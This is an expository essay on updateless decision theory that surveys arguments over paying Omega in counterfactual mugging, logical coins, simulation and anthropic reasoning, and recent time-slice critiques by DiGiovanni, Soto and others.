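Suppose she follows EDT and values a dollar for the other self at half a dollar of her own. She thinks that on heads Omega would have predicted payment with a probability of 95 per cent if she pays now, and 5 per cent if she refuses. Compared with refusing, paying is worth

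0.5 × (0.95 − 0.05) × 10,000 − 100 = $4,400.

If she follows orthodox CDT, she considers only what her payment would cause. Giving Omega $100 after tails can't affect the world where the coin landed heads, including any prediction made there. The payment therefore has no benefit and scores −$100, so she keeps the money even if she loves her counterfactual self as much as her own child.

The preference reading therefore needs both concern for counterfactual selves and a decision theory that considers more than an act's effects. Christiano did not have to address this in his 2022 essay because it was about the difference between EDT and UDT.

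Concern has one advantage over commitment, since it can motivate someone born into the problem. Stastny adds that this person must give enough credence to the existence of a world where she was born into the other branch. If she thinks such a world has only a one in twenty chance of existing, but cares about it fully and trusts Omega completely, paying is worth 0.05 × 10,000 − 100 = $400. He also notes that one could dispute whether this counts as caring about *counterfactual* worlds, since she thinks the other world may be real. If Beth is sure that it isn't real, this calculation gives her no reason to pay, and she has to value what would have happened there for its own sake.

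### A world that could not have existed

In another version, Omega uses the millionth digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks for $100. If it is odd, Omega gives $10,000 to anyone who would have paid if shown that it was even. You work out the digit, and it is even.

If the coin is logical, the self who receives the $10,000 exists in no possible world, as one of Dai's readers had observed. Stastny thinks it is counterintuitive and nonsensical to have intrinsic preferences about impossible worlds.

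A commitment can still lead to payment here, but only if she made it before she knew the digit. If she commits today, she presumably knows that pi begins 3.141, so she will refuse if Omega later uses the third decimal place and the result goes against her. She probably doesn't know the millionth digit, so she will pay if Omega uses that one, although she has since seen a proof that it is even.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, an earlier LessWrong post, contains an argument for going further. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks the reader to imagine an AI that has to write a successor:

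1. The successor will play Omega's game with the millionth digit of pi, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI can't compute the digit, but the successor will be able to.
2. For this purpose, only one thing about the successor matters, namely whether it pays when asked.
3. Choosing a successor that pays is the same as accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even.
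4. The AI thinks both results equally likely, so the bet is worth $4,950 to it, and it writes a successor that pays.

When the successor runs, it can prove that the digit is even, so to the successor, Omega's request is like asking for money because 2 + 2 = 4. If the successor is just the same AI at a later stage, reflective consistency seems to require the AI to keep its original odds for mathematical statements forever. The post calls these odds "logical degrees of caring" and describes the conclusion as startling.

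One commenter thought that fixed odds of this kind were very likely the right answer to what AI to write. He added that Dai was asking which decision theory to follow, a question that seemed much harder. The successor argument applies only to the first question.

#### Whether a digit differs from a coin

Another commenter saw no reason to treat the two kinds of ignorance differently. If a safe contains a fact about the world and its combination is the answer to a mathematical problem, not knowing what is in the safe feels just like not knowing the answer.

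In a reply, one writer distinguished between what an updateless agent learns from seeing a coin and from working out a digit. Seeing the coin tells her where she is among the possible worlds but doesn't change her list of them. If she works out a digit, she may learn that some worlds on the list were never possible, which changes the value of her whole strategy. He said he didn't know how to balance the views from before and after such a discovery, but thought the answer in this puzzle seemed to be not to pay.

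Beth can justify this distinction more easily than Anna can. With the same values, Beth can pay when Omega tosses a coin and refuse when it uses a digit, because only the coin leaves a possible person for her to care about. Anna's average is $4,950 in both games, so if she pays only in the coin game, she appears to be relying on something besides the average.

Leong thought the contrast between coins and digits was smaller than it looks. If the universe is deterministic, the coin could only ever have landed the way it did. We fail to see the contradiction in "it landed heads" because we lack information, and in "the digit is odd" because we lack computing power. He granted that we can describe two consistent worlds that both fit what we know for the coin, but not for the digit.

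#### What Omega would be predicting

The game may not make sense. Suppose the digit is odd, and Omega has to decide whether to give you the $10,000. It needs to know what you would have done after finding that the digit was even, but if you had checked, you would have found that it was odd.

Leong's solution is to have Omega predict how you respond to an *input* that represents the digit as even, whether or not that input describes a coherent situation. UDT can already accommodate this because it represents an agent as a program that maps inputs to outputs.

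A commenter on the older post proposed that Omega compare the lengths of proofs. A false statement implies everything, so if the digit is odd, one can prove both "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses". Omega could go by whichever statement has the shorter proof. If the agent's program plainly tells it to pay, that will usually be the first. Someone asked why an agent should suffer if the digit happened to have a very short proof, which might be shorter than any proof about the agent. The answer was that a digit works as a coin only if it is harder to settle than the agent's behaviour, and that nobody would have accepted a bet on "1 = 1".

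*Doubts about Updatelessness* also objects that such a game rewards an agent's "ritual of cognition" instead of what it does. To imagine the digit being different, Omega has to alter part of the agent's reasoning. One agent may compute the digit in such a roundabout way that the alteration doesn't affect its answer, so in Omega's imagined world it still believes in the original digit and pays. Another may compute it in a way that the alteration does affect, and so behave differently there. Omega could then give the prize to only one of them, even if the two act alike in every situation that could really arise. Earlier defenders of UDT limited their claims to games where only behaviour matters, and on this view it is unclear whether a game with a logical coin is one of them. Leong's version, where Omega supplies an input and observes the output, is easier to defend against this objection.

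He used that version to build a logical form of his own game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the digit turns out, and pays $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if shown the opposite result. Payers come out $9,900 ahead, as they do with a coin. Although the digit has only one possible value, the payer receives her money in the real world, because Omega's payment depends on how she would respond to a false statement about pi. Leong took this as a reason to pay in the one-sided game as well. As with the coin, however, a follower of EDT can pay in the two-sided game and refuse in the one-sided game.

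A reader suggested a more familiar case, based on the card game in which Alice hides her low cards so that Bob can't infer anything from a hidden one. A computer deals her card using a calculation that neither player can predict. If the calculation gives her a low card, a high one was never possible. Few card players would change their strategy on learning that a computer shuffles the deck. Regular players have an ordinary reason not to, since they expect to play more hands. In a single hand, hiding a low card still costs Alice 25 cents, and she would benefit only if she had been dealt a high card, which the calculation ruled out.

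#### Finding someone possible to care about

Beth may have a reason to pay even if she doesn't care about impossible people. Stastny mentions that there could be worlds where Omega bet the other way. The digit is even there too, but Omega asks for money if it is odd and pays out if it is even. A version of Beth in that world receives $10,000 if Omega predicts that she would have paid on being shown an odd digit. If the two decide the same way, Beth's paying is evidence that this other version, who is a possible person, gets the money.

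A commenter under the older post had applied similar reasoning to a puzzle of Dai's, in which an AI that wants paperclips can either have 10¹⁰ of them or let a rival have 10²⁰ staples. He argued that the roles are reversed in about half of all the universes where such games take place, so a UDT agent that wants paperclips gives up its own for the larger number of staples, knowing that agents that want staples do the same for paperclips elsewhere. The commenter saw that this depends on the goals having nothing to do with the millionth digit of pi, and asked what would happen if the AI wanted pieces of paper saying that the digit is odd.

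Stastny points to another limit. Omega may have picked its digit and its side of the bet by a fixed procedure you didn't know about, in which case there may be no world where it bet the other way. For this reason, another commenter thought you can't ignore how Omega designed the game. Omega's reason for tossing a real coin no longer matters once the coin has landed, but its choice of digit decides who pays.

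Another proposal, posted under Stastny's essay, relies on bargaining instead of concern. Of its three agents, O knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, U doesn't know whether it is odd or even, and E "knows" that it is even. No sane E could exist, so O has no direct reason to deal with her. But U can't rule her out and so takes her interests into account, and O has reason to deal with U. The three can then agree on a policy in which O makes sacrifices for E's sake, although O considers E's interests only because U does.

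This explains how an impossible person could enter the calculation without anyone having to believe she exists. The explanation depends on O having a reason to deal with U. If U is another agent who exists and can offer something in return, O has an ordinary motive. If U is O's own earlier, more ignorant self, O has already received whatever U could give her, and the proposal resembles the idea of cooperating with one's past self in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*.

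### The simulation argument

Suppose Omega uses an ordinary coin again instead of the digit, and predicts people by running copies of them. Then you might be a copy. If you are, the coin really landed heads, the $100 you hand over is simulated, and paying earns the real you $10,000.

This reason works for someone born into the problem. It also works for a follower of CDT, because if she is the copy, her choice does cause the payment. Even a slight suspicion of being the copy is enough. If *s* is the probability that you are the copy, paying is better when *s* × 10,000 is more than (1 − *s*) × 100, which means *s* is above 1 in 101.

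But you have to doubt Omega's statement that the coin landed tails, which is false if you are a copy. Stastny remarks that this subtly breaks the assumption that Omega is honest. Once you doubt the statement, you pay as an updateful agent. You need to care somewhat about the real self outside the simulation, but not about a self who doesn't exist.

If you have worked out that a digit of pi is even, you can be a copy in a world where it is odd only if Omega has also tampered with your calculation. Some people might allow a one in a hundred chance of that for the millionth digit, but it is harder to allow for 2 + 2 = 4.

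#### How many copies, and how likely you are to be one

Cooper and colleagues asked whether a follower of CDT can always arrive at the policy that is best ex ante by adopting suitable beliefs about which copy she might be.

In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor that runs one simulation, suppose the player has an even chance of being the simulation. If she is simulated, taking one box gains the real player $1,000,000, and if she is real, it costs her $1,000. The expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

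The probabilities become controversial when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose it is right 75 per cent of the time because it tosses a coin, fills the closed box at random on heads, and simulates the player on tails. Heads then results in one player, and tails in two, one real and one simulated. "Halfers" say you should still give tails a probability of 1/2, so your chance of being the simulation is 1/4. "Thirders" count the copies you would expect in each position, so the probability of tails is 2/3 and your chance of being the simulation is 1/3.

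With a prize of $1,000,000, both groups take one box. An illustrative prize of $2,500 separates them.

| Method | Value of taking one box, compared with both |
|---|---|
| Ex ante | (0.75 − 0.25) × 2,500 − 1,000 = +$250 |
| CDT with thirding | 1/3 × 2,500 − 2/3 × 1,000 = +$167 |
| CDT with halfing | 1/4 × 2,500 − 3/4 × 1,000 = −$125 |

The thirder's figure is two thirds of the ex ante figure, because thirding spreads the same total over an average of one and a half copies of the player. The two figures therefore always have the same sign in this game. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general result of this kind in 1997. When everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of her, a policy that is best ex ante is always compatible with CDT and thirding.

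The same rule applies to Omega's game. If Omega runs a copy only when the coin lands heads, you should expect as many copies on heads as real players on tails. So your chance of being the copy is one half, and paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, the same as its expected value before the toss.

#### Predictors that don't run copies

Many predictors work without simulating anyone, perhaps by studying your past or relying on your similarity to someone else. Stastny worries that even Omega might run only a rough simulation of a very capable agent, because a full one would take a lot of computation, and that the rough version might choose differently from the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might treat anything certain to act as she does as though it were a copy of her, whatever it is made of.

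They formalise this with a model in which the agent chooses a policy, which may involve randomising. Other parts of the world, which they call dependants, follow policies of their own, and a "dependence function" specifies how each of those policies varies with the agent's. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is a dependant. The outcome has the same value to the agent wherever in the scenario she thinks she might be.

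They prove results of increasing generality:

- For some dependence functions, one can describe the dependant exactly as though it ran a fixed number of simulations and then acted on the results. This works only if the function is a polynomial that one can write with no negative coefficients.
- If the function is merely continuous, so that a small enough change in the agent's policy makes only a small change in the dependant's, models with more and more simulations approximate it. Their best policies converge on the best policies in the original problem.
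- If the function is differentiable, meaning that its slope is well defined everywhere, the agent doesn't need an explicit simulation model. The paper gives a rule for how likely she should think it is that she is each dependant, roughly in proportion to how strongly the dependant responds to her policy. Every policy that is best ex ante is then compatible with CDT.

A policy is "compatible" if an agent who expects to follow it sees no gain in departing from it. Much worse policies may also be compatible. In the paper's example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora must each decide whether to betray the other. Theodora takes a drug that stops her from forming memories and decides twice, and Dorothea suffers if Theodora betrays her even once. Theodora reasons like Dorothea but less firmly. She cooperates five times in six if Dorothea is sure to cooperate, and one time in six if Dorothea is sure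 to betray her.

Dorothea can model each of Theodora's decisions as the result of three simulations of herself, with Theodora usually following the majority. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she thinks she has a 1/7 chance of being real. Her best policy ex ante is to cooperate about 88 per cent of the time, and if she expects to do that, CDT gives her no reason to change. But the argument only permits the updateless choice and doesn't require it, because CDT also gives her no reason to change if she expects always to betray her sister, or if she expects to cooperate about 36 per cent of the time, which is her worst policy.

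The beliefs are also less like ordinary beliefs than they first appear. In a second version of the twins' game, one of the paper's methods gives Dorothea a one in three chance of being herself and another gives her one in six, yet both support full cooperation. Someone who literally thinks she may be in a simulation wants to know how likely that is. If nothing settles which number is right, the numbers look like weights chosen to reproduce a good policy, much as Armstrong's coupon buyers could reach the same price from different probabilities and values. Cooper and colleagues are open about looking for beliefs that would justify the policy.

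#### Where the argument fails

The results need smooth predictors. Suppose a predictor fills the box only for people who are certain to take one box, and treats a 99.9 per cent chance like no chance. Its dependence function jumps, so the methods don't apply. Cooper and colleagues prove that in at least one problem with such jumps, no reasonable beliefs make the best policy compatible with CDT. They call beliefs reasonable if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of her that might exist, understands that the copy does what she does, and gives no probability to being in a position that has no chance of arising. They also require that the dependants, once their policies are fixed, randomise independently each time they act.

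This argument is very different from Beth's because it rules out positions that can't arise. Dorothea never has to imagine being someone who couldn't exist, and her calculations only concern an outcome that she herself will live with.

The argument is also most fragile where it relies on that single shared outcome. Stastny imagines an agent that cares only about paperclips. Omega could predict it by simulating an agent that decides in the same way but cares only about staplers. If the paperclip agent is real, it loses paperclips by paying. If it is a simulation, the real agent wants staplers, which the paperclip agent doesn't care about. A follower of CDT has no reason to pay in either case. Stastny thinks the problem mainly affects followers of CDT, since a follower of EDT can treat her own choice as evidence of what the other version does. A standing commitment also survives the change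 of goals if Omega copies it along with the rest of the agent's way of deciding.

### Paying because the other theories fail

A person may also come to UDT by elimination. In the typical route Stastny describes, the person first rejects CDT because it implies taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She then rejects EDT because of the smoking lesion, a hypothetical where a lesion causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes, while smoking itself is harmless. Under EDT, it seems she shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A defender of EDT answers that she already feels the urge to smoke, and once she takes that into account, her choice provides no further evidence about the lesion. So she returns to EDT.

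XOR blackmail may then lead her to give up EDT as well. A reliable predictor sends her a letter only if either her house is sound and she will pay him, or it has termites and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is evidence that the house is sound, so EDT recommends it, even though paying has no effect on the termites. She moves on to timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of functional decision theory, or decides to become Son of X. Then she notices that none of these recommends paying Omega when its demand depends on a digit of pi and she was born into the problem, which leaves only UDT.

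Her last step assumes that refusing in that case is a mistake. Stastny replies that whether it is a mistake depends on your perspective. If you already know the world where Omega hands out the money is impossible, it is natural to say you win by keeping your $100. You need a reason to give that world any weight, and the available ones have already been considered: you care about impossible worlds, you may be in a simulation, or Omega bet the other way somewhere.

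He is more persuaded by the complaint that updateful theories have to rely on anthropic reasoning, which means trying to work out who and where you are from the fact that you exist and observe something. Someone who combines EDT with thirding can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money, and so can someone who combines CDT with halfing. In the game with the $2,500 prize, a follower of CDT has to settle the dispute between halfers and thirders before she can choose a box. A UDT agent compares $1,875 for one box with $1,625 for two, without asking how likely she is to be the simulation. Stastny thinks most of the case for UDT comes from these problems with anthropic reasoning.

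Unlike Anna's and Beth's arguments, this argument for UDT is that it avoids confusion, and it can appeal to someone with no particular feelings about people who saw heads. She still has to decide what her original probabilities are, whether they should cover mathematical facts as well as coins, and how to turn the theory into a definite procedure. Stastny suggests settling these details by asking which updateless choices we would endorse by our current standards, which brings back the reasons she had hoped to do without.

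A commenter doubted that anyone could escape anthropic reasoning. To judge how probable a world is, given that you exist, you need to know how likely you were to exist if that world were real, and every anthropic theory is an attempt to answer that question. A UDT agent doesn't ask it, because she never revises her original probabilities. But she must still decide how much weight to give a world with two copies of her compared with a world with one, and Armstrong's buyers priced the same coupon differently because they made that decision differently.

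## 2024–2026: whether a later self is bound by an earlier plan

Someone who pays Omega because of a standing commitment is deferring to an earlier self who knew less than she does. Recent critics of updatelessness have focused on this deference, asking why a person who has seen how the coin landed should carry out a plan that made sense only to someone who hadn't.

### Two deciders who share a goal

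The critics take their main idea from the philosopher Brian Hedden's *Time-slice rationality* (2015). Hedden thinks that whether you are rational at a given moment depends only on your state at that moment. He therefore rejects two familiar rules about belief. Under conditionalization, your new beliefs should be your old ones, updated on what you have learned. Hedden thinks you should instead believe what your present evidence supports. Under reflection, you should defer now to the beliefs you expect to hold later. Hedden thinks you should defer to your future self only as you would to any other expert.

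DiGiovanni, who has worked on decision theory at the Center on Long-Term Risk, applies the idea to plans in *Against dynamic consistency*. On his account, you before an observation and you after it are two decision-makers with mostly the same values but different evidence, and there is no privileged standpoint on which both could agree. He argues that the later one should treat the earlier one no differently from any other agent she might need to coordinate with.

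Suppose the earlier and later selves make a series of choices that is certain to turn out worse, by the values they share, than some other series. DiGiovanni says the later self has not necessarily made a mistake, because she had only her own choice to make and only needed to make that one well. Like Strotz's sophisticated planner, the earlier self can still protect herself, for instance by turning down a tempting first offer because she foresees what the later self will do next.

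Schwarz's principle of dynamic consistency, which ties choosing a plan to carrying it out, seems to contradict this directly, but Schwarz considers only agents who learn nothing relevant about the world between one choice and the next. That excludes anyone who sees how a coin lands. DiGiovanni grants that most everyday plans meet Schwarz's condition. If you decide to make tea and walk to the kitchen, you usually learn nothing on the way that bears on the decision.

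### Intending and binding

DiGiovanni's main test case is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can see whether the $1 million is there before you choose. Beforehand, you would like your later self to leave the $1,000 in the other box, so that the predictor fills the big one. But you may not be able to make that decision for your later self in advance.

He agrees that you should if you can bind your later self, meaning that something about your mind will make her leave the money. You don't need an updateless theory to see why. An intention is weaker than that, and he compares forming one to declaring your support for a social norm, which does not oblige other people to follow it.

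A defender can answer that the later self shares your values and wants you both to be rich. DiGiovanni accepts that she wants the million, but she can see whether it is in the box, and nothing she does now makes it more likely to be there. Saying that she is choosing the *policy* of taking one box doesn't help, because that policy earns the most money only from the perspective of someone who doesn't know what the boxes contain, and she does. If the result is bad, DiGiovanni blames the earlier self's inability to bind her.

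People seem to steer their later selves by intention all the time, as when they resolve to go to the gym and then go. DiGiovanni thinks these cases work because the later self ends up wanting to follow through. Someone who has made the effort to get to the gym would find it more annoying to turn back than to exercise. Someone who has promised to keep a friend's secret will hopefully have a conscience that makes her not want to tell it. But DiGiovanni struggles to imagine that, after talking himself into leaving the $1,000 and then seeing it in the open box, he would feel worse about taking it than about leaving it.

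*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* gives a more general account of why past plans seem to bind us. A diachronic norm is a rule about how your attitudes or actions at one time should fit with those at another. On this account, we care what stories people can plausibly tell about our lives, and our social nature has made this concern inescapable. So a person who simply does what is best given everything she now cares about will often act as if a rule required her to keep to her plans.

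This account makes loyalty to a past self a preference, but a different one from Beth's. Beth wants her counterfactual self to have the $10,000, so she has less reason to pay as the prize shrinks. Someone who wants her life to make a good story might pay the same amount to keep her word whatever the prize was, and she could be indifferent to the person who saw heads. But this preference gives her a reason to pay only if she has already given her word. Nesov's player had never heard of the game, so she would break no resolution by refusing.

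DiGiovanni concedes that the earlier self may benefit if her successor *believes* in updatelessness. This is consistent with time-slice rationality, which describes what it is to choose well without implying that people who believe in it will prosper. He worries that people will apply the justification for updatelessness where it no longer holds. For example, it gives people whom a machine has just created no reason to be updateless, because they had no earlier selves who wanted to bind them. He has similar doubts about being updateless towards logical facts.

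He also suspects that some people mistake intentions for commitments, and so make a sacrifice without getting the benefits of a real commitment. This worry seems weaker, because Omega rewards people who would pay, and someone who reliably hands over the $100 is such a person, whether or not she could have refused. The people most likely to miss the reward are those who sincerely intend to pay but would keep the money when the time came, since a good predictor would foresee that.

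### The bomb in the city

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had expressed the opposite intuition about Parfit's traveller. If he were stranded in the desert, Carlsmith would gladly set up a costly device to make himself pay the driver, such as a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't. With the bomb in place, he should pay according to every theory. But if he would go to that much trouble, he wondered, "why not skip all this expensive faff with the bomb" and just pay?

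Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million, the reward is $1,000 and the bomb costs $500. A traveller who needs the bomb ends up $998,500 ahead, while one who can pay without it ends up $999,000 ahead. It looks perverse to say that only the first acts rationally in the city.

DiGiovanni answers with a parallel case in which your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you in the city with the driver. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She is glad that you are alive, but she doesn't burn the money because doing so would do nothing to keep you alive. DiGiovanni thinks that the traveller in the city is in the same position as the mother.

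The parallel is incomplete because the driver rescued the traveller after predicting what the traveller would do, not what the mother would do. If the driver had stopped only because she predicted that the mother would burn $5, more people might feel that the mother should burn it. DiGiovanni could still reply that burning the money can no longer do any good, but that reply assumes the principle that the example was supposed to support.

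In notes to Carlsmith that he later published, Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, denied that the traveller gives up a sure gain by paying. If the driver read her correctly, a traveller who wouldn't pay is dead in the desert, so she can't be in the city with her money. Soares compared this to a choice between a cookie and a bump on the head, where the person offering the choice also tells you that you will take the bump. Taking the cookie would make that statement false, so you need to know what happens if it is false. If the answer is that you die alone in a desert, you should take the bump.

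Real drivers make mistakes, so Soares divides the problem into cases. Suppose the driver reasons correctly about 95 per cent of people and in effect tosses a coin for the rest, which makes her right 97.5 per cent of the time. Everyone agrees that the traveller should keep the money if a coin decided. Soares says the main theories also agree on how to combine the cases, so they must disagree about the case where the driver reasoned correctly. He argues that in this case, imagining yourself in the city with the money is as mistaken as imagining that you betray an exact twin who cooperates.

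Carlsmith tried defending the traveller who keeps her money by arguing that she is clearly in the city, so not paying would only show that the driver had misread her. Soares answered that she doesn't control the driver's accuracy. Carlsmith also thought that an objector might consider false claims about what would happen worse than strange claims about what is rational. Soares agreed that this was a valid objection to his actual position.

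The traveller in Soares's version pays because she thinks her own life depends on it, not out of loyalty to anyone, so the argument is purely strategic. For the same reason, it doesn't extend to Omega's game. Nesov's coin lands tails half the time whatever kind of person you are, and Omega asks everyone who gets tails for $100. Refusing is consistent with everything in the description and doesn't expose the person to a worse outcome.

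### Two bets that lose together

Critics of the time-slice view can point to people who lose money by following it. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person would accept one at a time but that together lose her money whatever happens. DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) considers one that takes several days to complete.

On Sunday, scientists toss a fair coin and put a woman called Beauty to sleep. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and she can't tell the two awakenings apart. They offer her one bet before she sleeps and another each time she wakes. With stakes in whole dollars, the bets look like this:

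| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Bet on waking | −$19 | +$6 on each of two days |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Sunday's bet is worth 0.5 × 17 − 0.5 × 14 = $1.50 to her, so she takes it. Suppose she is a thirder when she wakes, so she gives tails a probability of two thirds. If she also follows EDT, she assumes she makes the same choice on both days. The second bet is then worth 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12, or about $1.67, so she takes that too. Together, the two bets lose her $2 whichever way the coin landed.

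Critics conclude that she should give up either EDT or thirding. DiGiovanni replies that it depends on what she could do on Sunday. If she could commit then, she would commit to taking only the first bet, and nobody would exploit her. If she couldn't, she wakes to a single bet that is good by her present beliefs. He cites Hedden's observation that separate people can all act rationally and still predictably produce a result that is bad for all of them. Anyone who denies that this can happen with one person's successive selves is assuming that the time-slice view is wrong.

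Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, takes such losses more seriously. He thinks that when a person's evidence about where she is in the world gets worse, she should keep the beliefs her earlier evidence supported, partly because she would otherwise be open to simple Dutch books and could expect her beliefs to become less accurate. He and Meacham had each published a rule of this kind for revising beliefs. In *Dynamic rationality*, Schwarz says that under the usual idealised conditions only people who follow such a rule are safe from Dutch books spread over time, though he doesn't think he and Meacham have convinced anyone. So Schwarz lets an earlier self constrain what a later one believes, but he still takes both transparent boxes.

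Refusing to update doesn't guarantee good results either. In another of DiGiovanni's cases, one of ten people, picked at random, gets a red jacket if a coin lands heads, and all ten do if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays, say, $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Before the jackets are handed out, planning to accept has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.5 × 1, a loss of 25 cents per person.

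Now you find that you are wearing red. If you care only about yourself and still give heads a probability of one half, the deal looks worth 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = $2, and you accept. If you treat the jacket as evidence, the probability of heads falls to 1/11 and you refuse. You also refuse if you keep the probability at one half but care equally about all ten people and expect them to choose as you do, since the deal then costs the group an average of $2.50. So you can ignore the jacket as evidence about the coin and still follow the plan that was best beforehand, provided that you care about the others.

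Some people hold as a basic principle that one should do whatever was best ex ante. DiGiovanni says he can't call them wrong, but he sees no reason to decide as though he were still in the earlier position, because the world where the coin landed the other way doesn't exist.

### How far back the binding goes

In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai pointed out that a person may want to make herself updateless without settling on a particular plan, because her later self will be better at working one out. Agents that do this will tend to have updateless successors, so updateless agents will probably make most of the decisions in the universe in the long run. Dai thought it would be odd if almost nobody used the philosophically correct way to decide.

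DiGiovanni didn't find it odd. Those agents are updateless because their predecessors bound them, and he has no such predecessor. He thinks you should make yourself updateless with respect to the beliefs you have when you do it, including whatever you have learned by then.

Dai then asked what was special about that day. Suppose you resolve that, if you ever become convinced of updatelessness, you will adopt it starting from today's beliefs. When the time comes, you might reflect that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the subject, and that only an accident prevented it. You could then correct the accident by acting as if you had made the resolution at fifteen, and Dai saw nothing to stop you. DiGiovanni answered that this would correct a mistake only from a hypothetical predecessor's point of view, and that from his own there was no mistake to correct.

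Dai said he was still in essentially the same position as in 2011, when he had asked whether a person should freeze her selfish values or rewind them. DiGiovanni's ultimate justification for not updating is that he expects the policy to help him in future. This reason is purely strategic, and it applies only from the date he adopts the policy.

He added, "I simply don't care about counterfactual worlds," which makes him sound like Beth with her concern set to zero. But he takes his probabilities to measure how likely each world is to be the only real one, not how much he cares about it. This is one of the four interpretations Dai listed in 2009.

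Another reader asked Dai whether he would want his ten-year-old self to have been able to lock in his later choices. A child knows so little that their plans may be poor even by their own standards, and the same is true of any self that fixes a policy early.

### What the earlier self did not know

Martín Soto, who had worked with Abram Demski on agents that are updateless about logic, centred an essay on this problem in February 2024. He accepts that if you have some starting beliefs and want to do as well as possible by them, you should be updateless. He also describes the refuser in terms Beth would recognise, as someone who stops caring about a world once she learns that it doesn't exist, which he says is not so different from a change in her goals. But he has doubts about relying on the starting beliefs.

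Suppose you might one day play Omega's game with the trillionth digit of pi. If you work out the digit and let your choice depend on it, Omega will foresee that you would refuse when the result goes against you. But knowing the digit could also be useful elsewhere. If you were sure that its only other use was on a quiz show that asks whether it is odd, you could plan to use your knowledge there and ignore it in Omega's game. Usually you can't foresee every situation where a fact might help or hurt you, so you have to guess which of your choices should depend on it.

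An agent can't avoid guessing by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, other agents can exploit the dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent was already updateless.

Soto thinks the problem is most serious when agents try to predict each other, as in the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. In an illustrative version, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 10, and the one who swerves gets −1. If both swerve, each gets 0. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −100.

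In a game of Chicken, a driver who waits to see what her opponent does will always avoid a crash. But if he knows she will do this, he will go straight, and she will get −1. She might do better to commit to going straight at once, before she has thought much about him. If she believes there is a 98 per cent chance that he will swerve, this commitment is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8. But if he reasons the same way from a similarly hasty belief, they crash, even though each followed the policy that looked best given their starting beliefs.

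Yudkowsky replied that he didn't recognise updatelessness in this description. He said an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to new information in the way its past self would have wanted. In his view, updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, since the agent can find out which branch it is in and still coordinate with its counterfactual selves. He made an exception for a perverse agent that punishes others for knowing something, and thought such an agent would have to lose by punishing them.

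Soto agreed, and said he had been caricaturing when he described agents as scared to learn. The agent can learn anything, but it must decide in advance which of its actions will depend on which information, using beliefs from before it understood the situation. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may choose conflicting policies. Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to find a way to cooperate. Soto had seen no convincing argument for this, and noted that getting smarter does not make it easier to beat a copy of yourself at Go.

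Yudkowsky's reply shows that an updateless agent doesn't have to avoid information, but the agent's plan may still be bad. The two drivers who crash both followed their earlier plans exactly. This is awkward for Anna, who recommends updatelessness to everyone whatever their goals, because the policy is only the best way to serve an agent's goals according to the agent's starting beliefs, which may have been foolish.

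One reader proposed that if the other driver has irrevocably committed himself to going straight, you should go straight often enough to make him wish he had cooperated. The two of you could have cooperated by, say, letting a coin decide who swerves, which would have been worth an average of 4.5 to each of you. With the figures above, you would need to go straight slightly more than 5 per cent of the time. But once you know that he won't swerve, this lowers your own expected result from −1 to about −6, and it can't change his mind because he is already committed.

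Soto asked why you would want to carry out the threat after learning what the other driver will do. He guessed that you would have to value fairness, or counterfactual outcomes, for their own sake. If he is right, carrying out the threat requires such a preference, even though making it was good strategy.

Another reader, who knew the academic work on plans, questioned Soto's description of CDT and EDT as unstable. The reader argued that a sophisticated planner foresees that she would refuse Omega, so she never plans to pay and has no plan to break. Soto explained that he called a theory "unstable" when its followers would act differently if they could commit themselves. The reader replied that this seemed to beg the question, and asked whether instability in that sense was a problem.

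### Keeping an open mind

Open-minded updatelessness, proposed in 2023, is meant to limit the damage that an ignorant earlier self can do. An open-minded agent does not abandon its policy just because it learns which of the possibilities it had already considered is real. But if it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its starting beliefs to include it, then works out which policy is best given those revised beliefs.

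For example, suppose an agent has planned to pay Omega and sees tails. It then thinks for the first time of No-mega, a being who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. The agent asks what probability it would have assigned to No-mega at the start. At 40 per cent, paying is worth 0.6 × 4,950 = $2,970 and refusing is worth 0.4 × 10,000 = $4,000, so it drops its plan and refuses. At 10 per cent, paying is worth $4,455 and refusing $1,000, so it pays. In both cases, it ignores that the coin landed tails.

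Someone defending the proposal against Soto argued that if an agent knows of specific, weighty enough reasons why staying open-minded would be harmful, perhaps because others would punish it, the theory itself can recommend stopping. If the agent knows of no such reasons, the defender said, it would be arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded will do harm. Soto thought this left the basic trade-off in place and helped mainly by identifying partial commitments that look safe given what we know now, though he said others disagreed.

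He later suggested that real agents resemble a pair of reasoners. A small, slow one sets the policies, and a large, fast one follows them. If the slow one thinks paying Omega is right, the fast one will pay for a long time. But the slow one also learns and may eventually change its mind.

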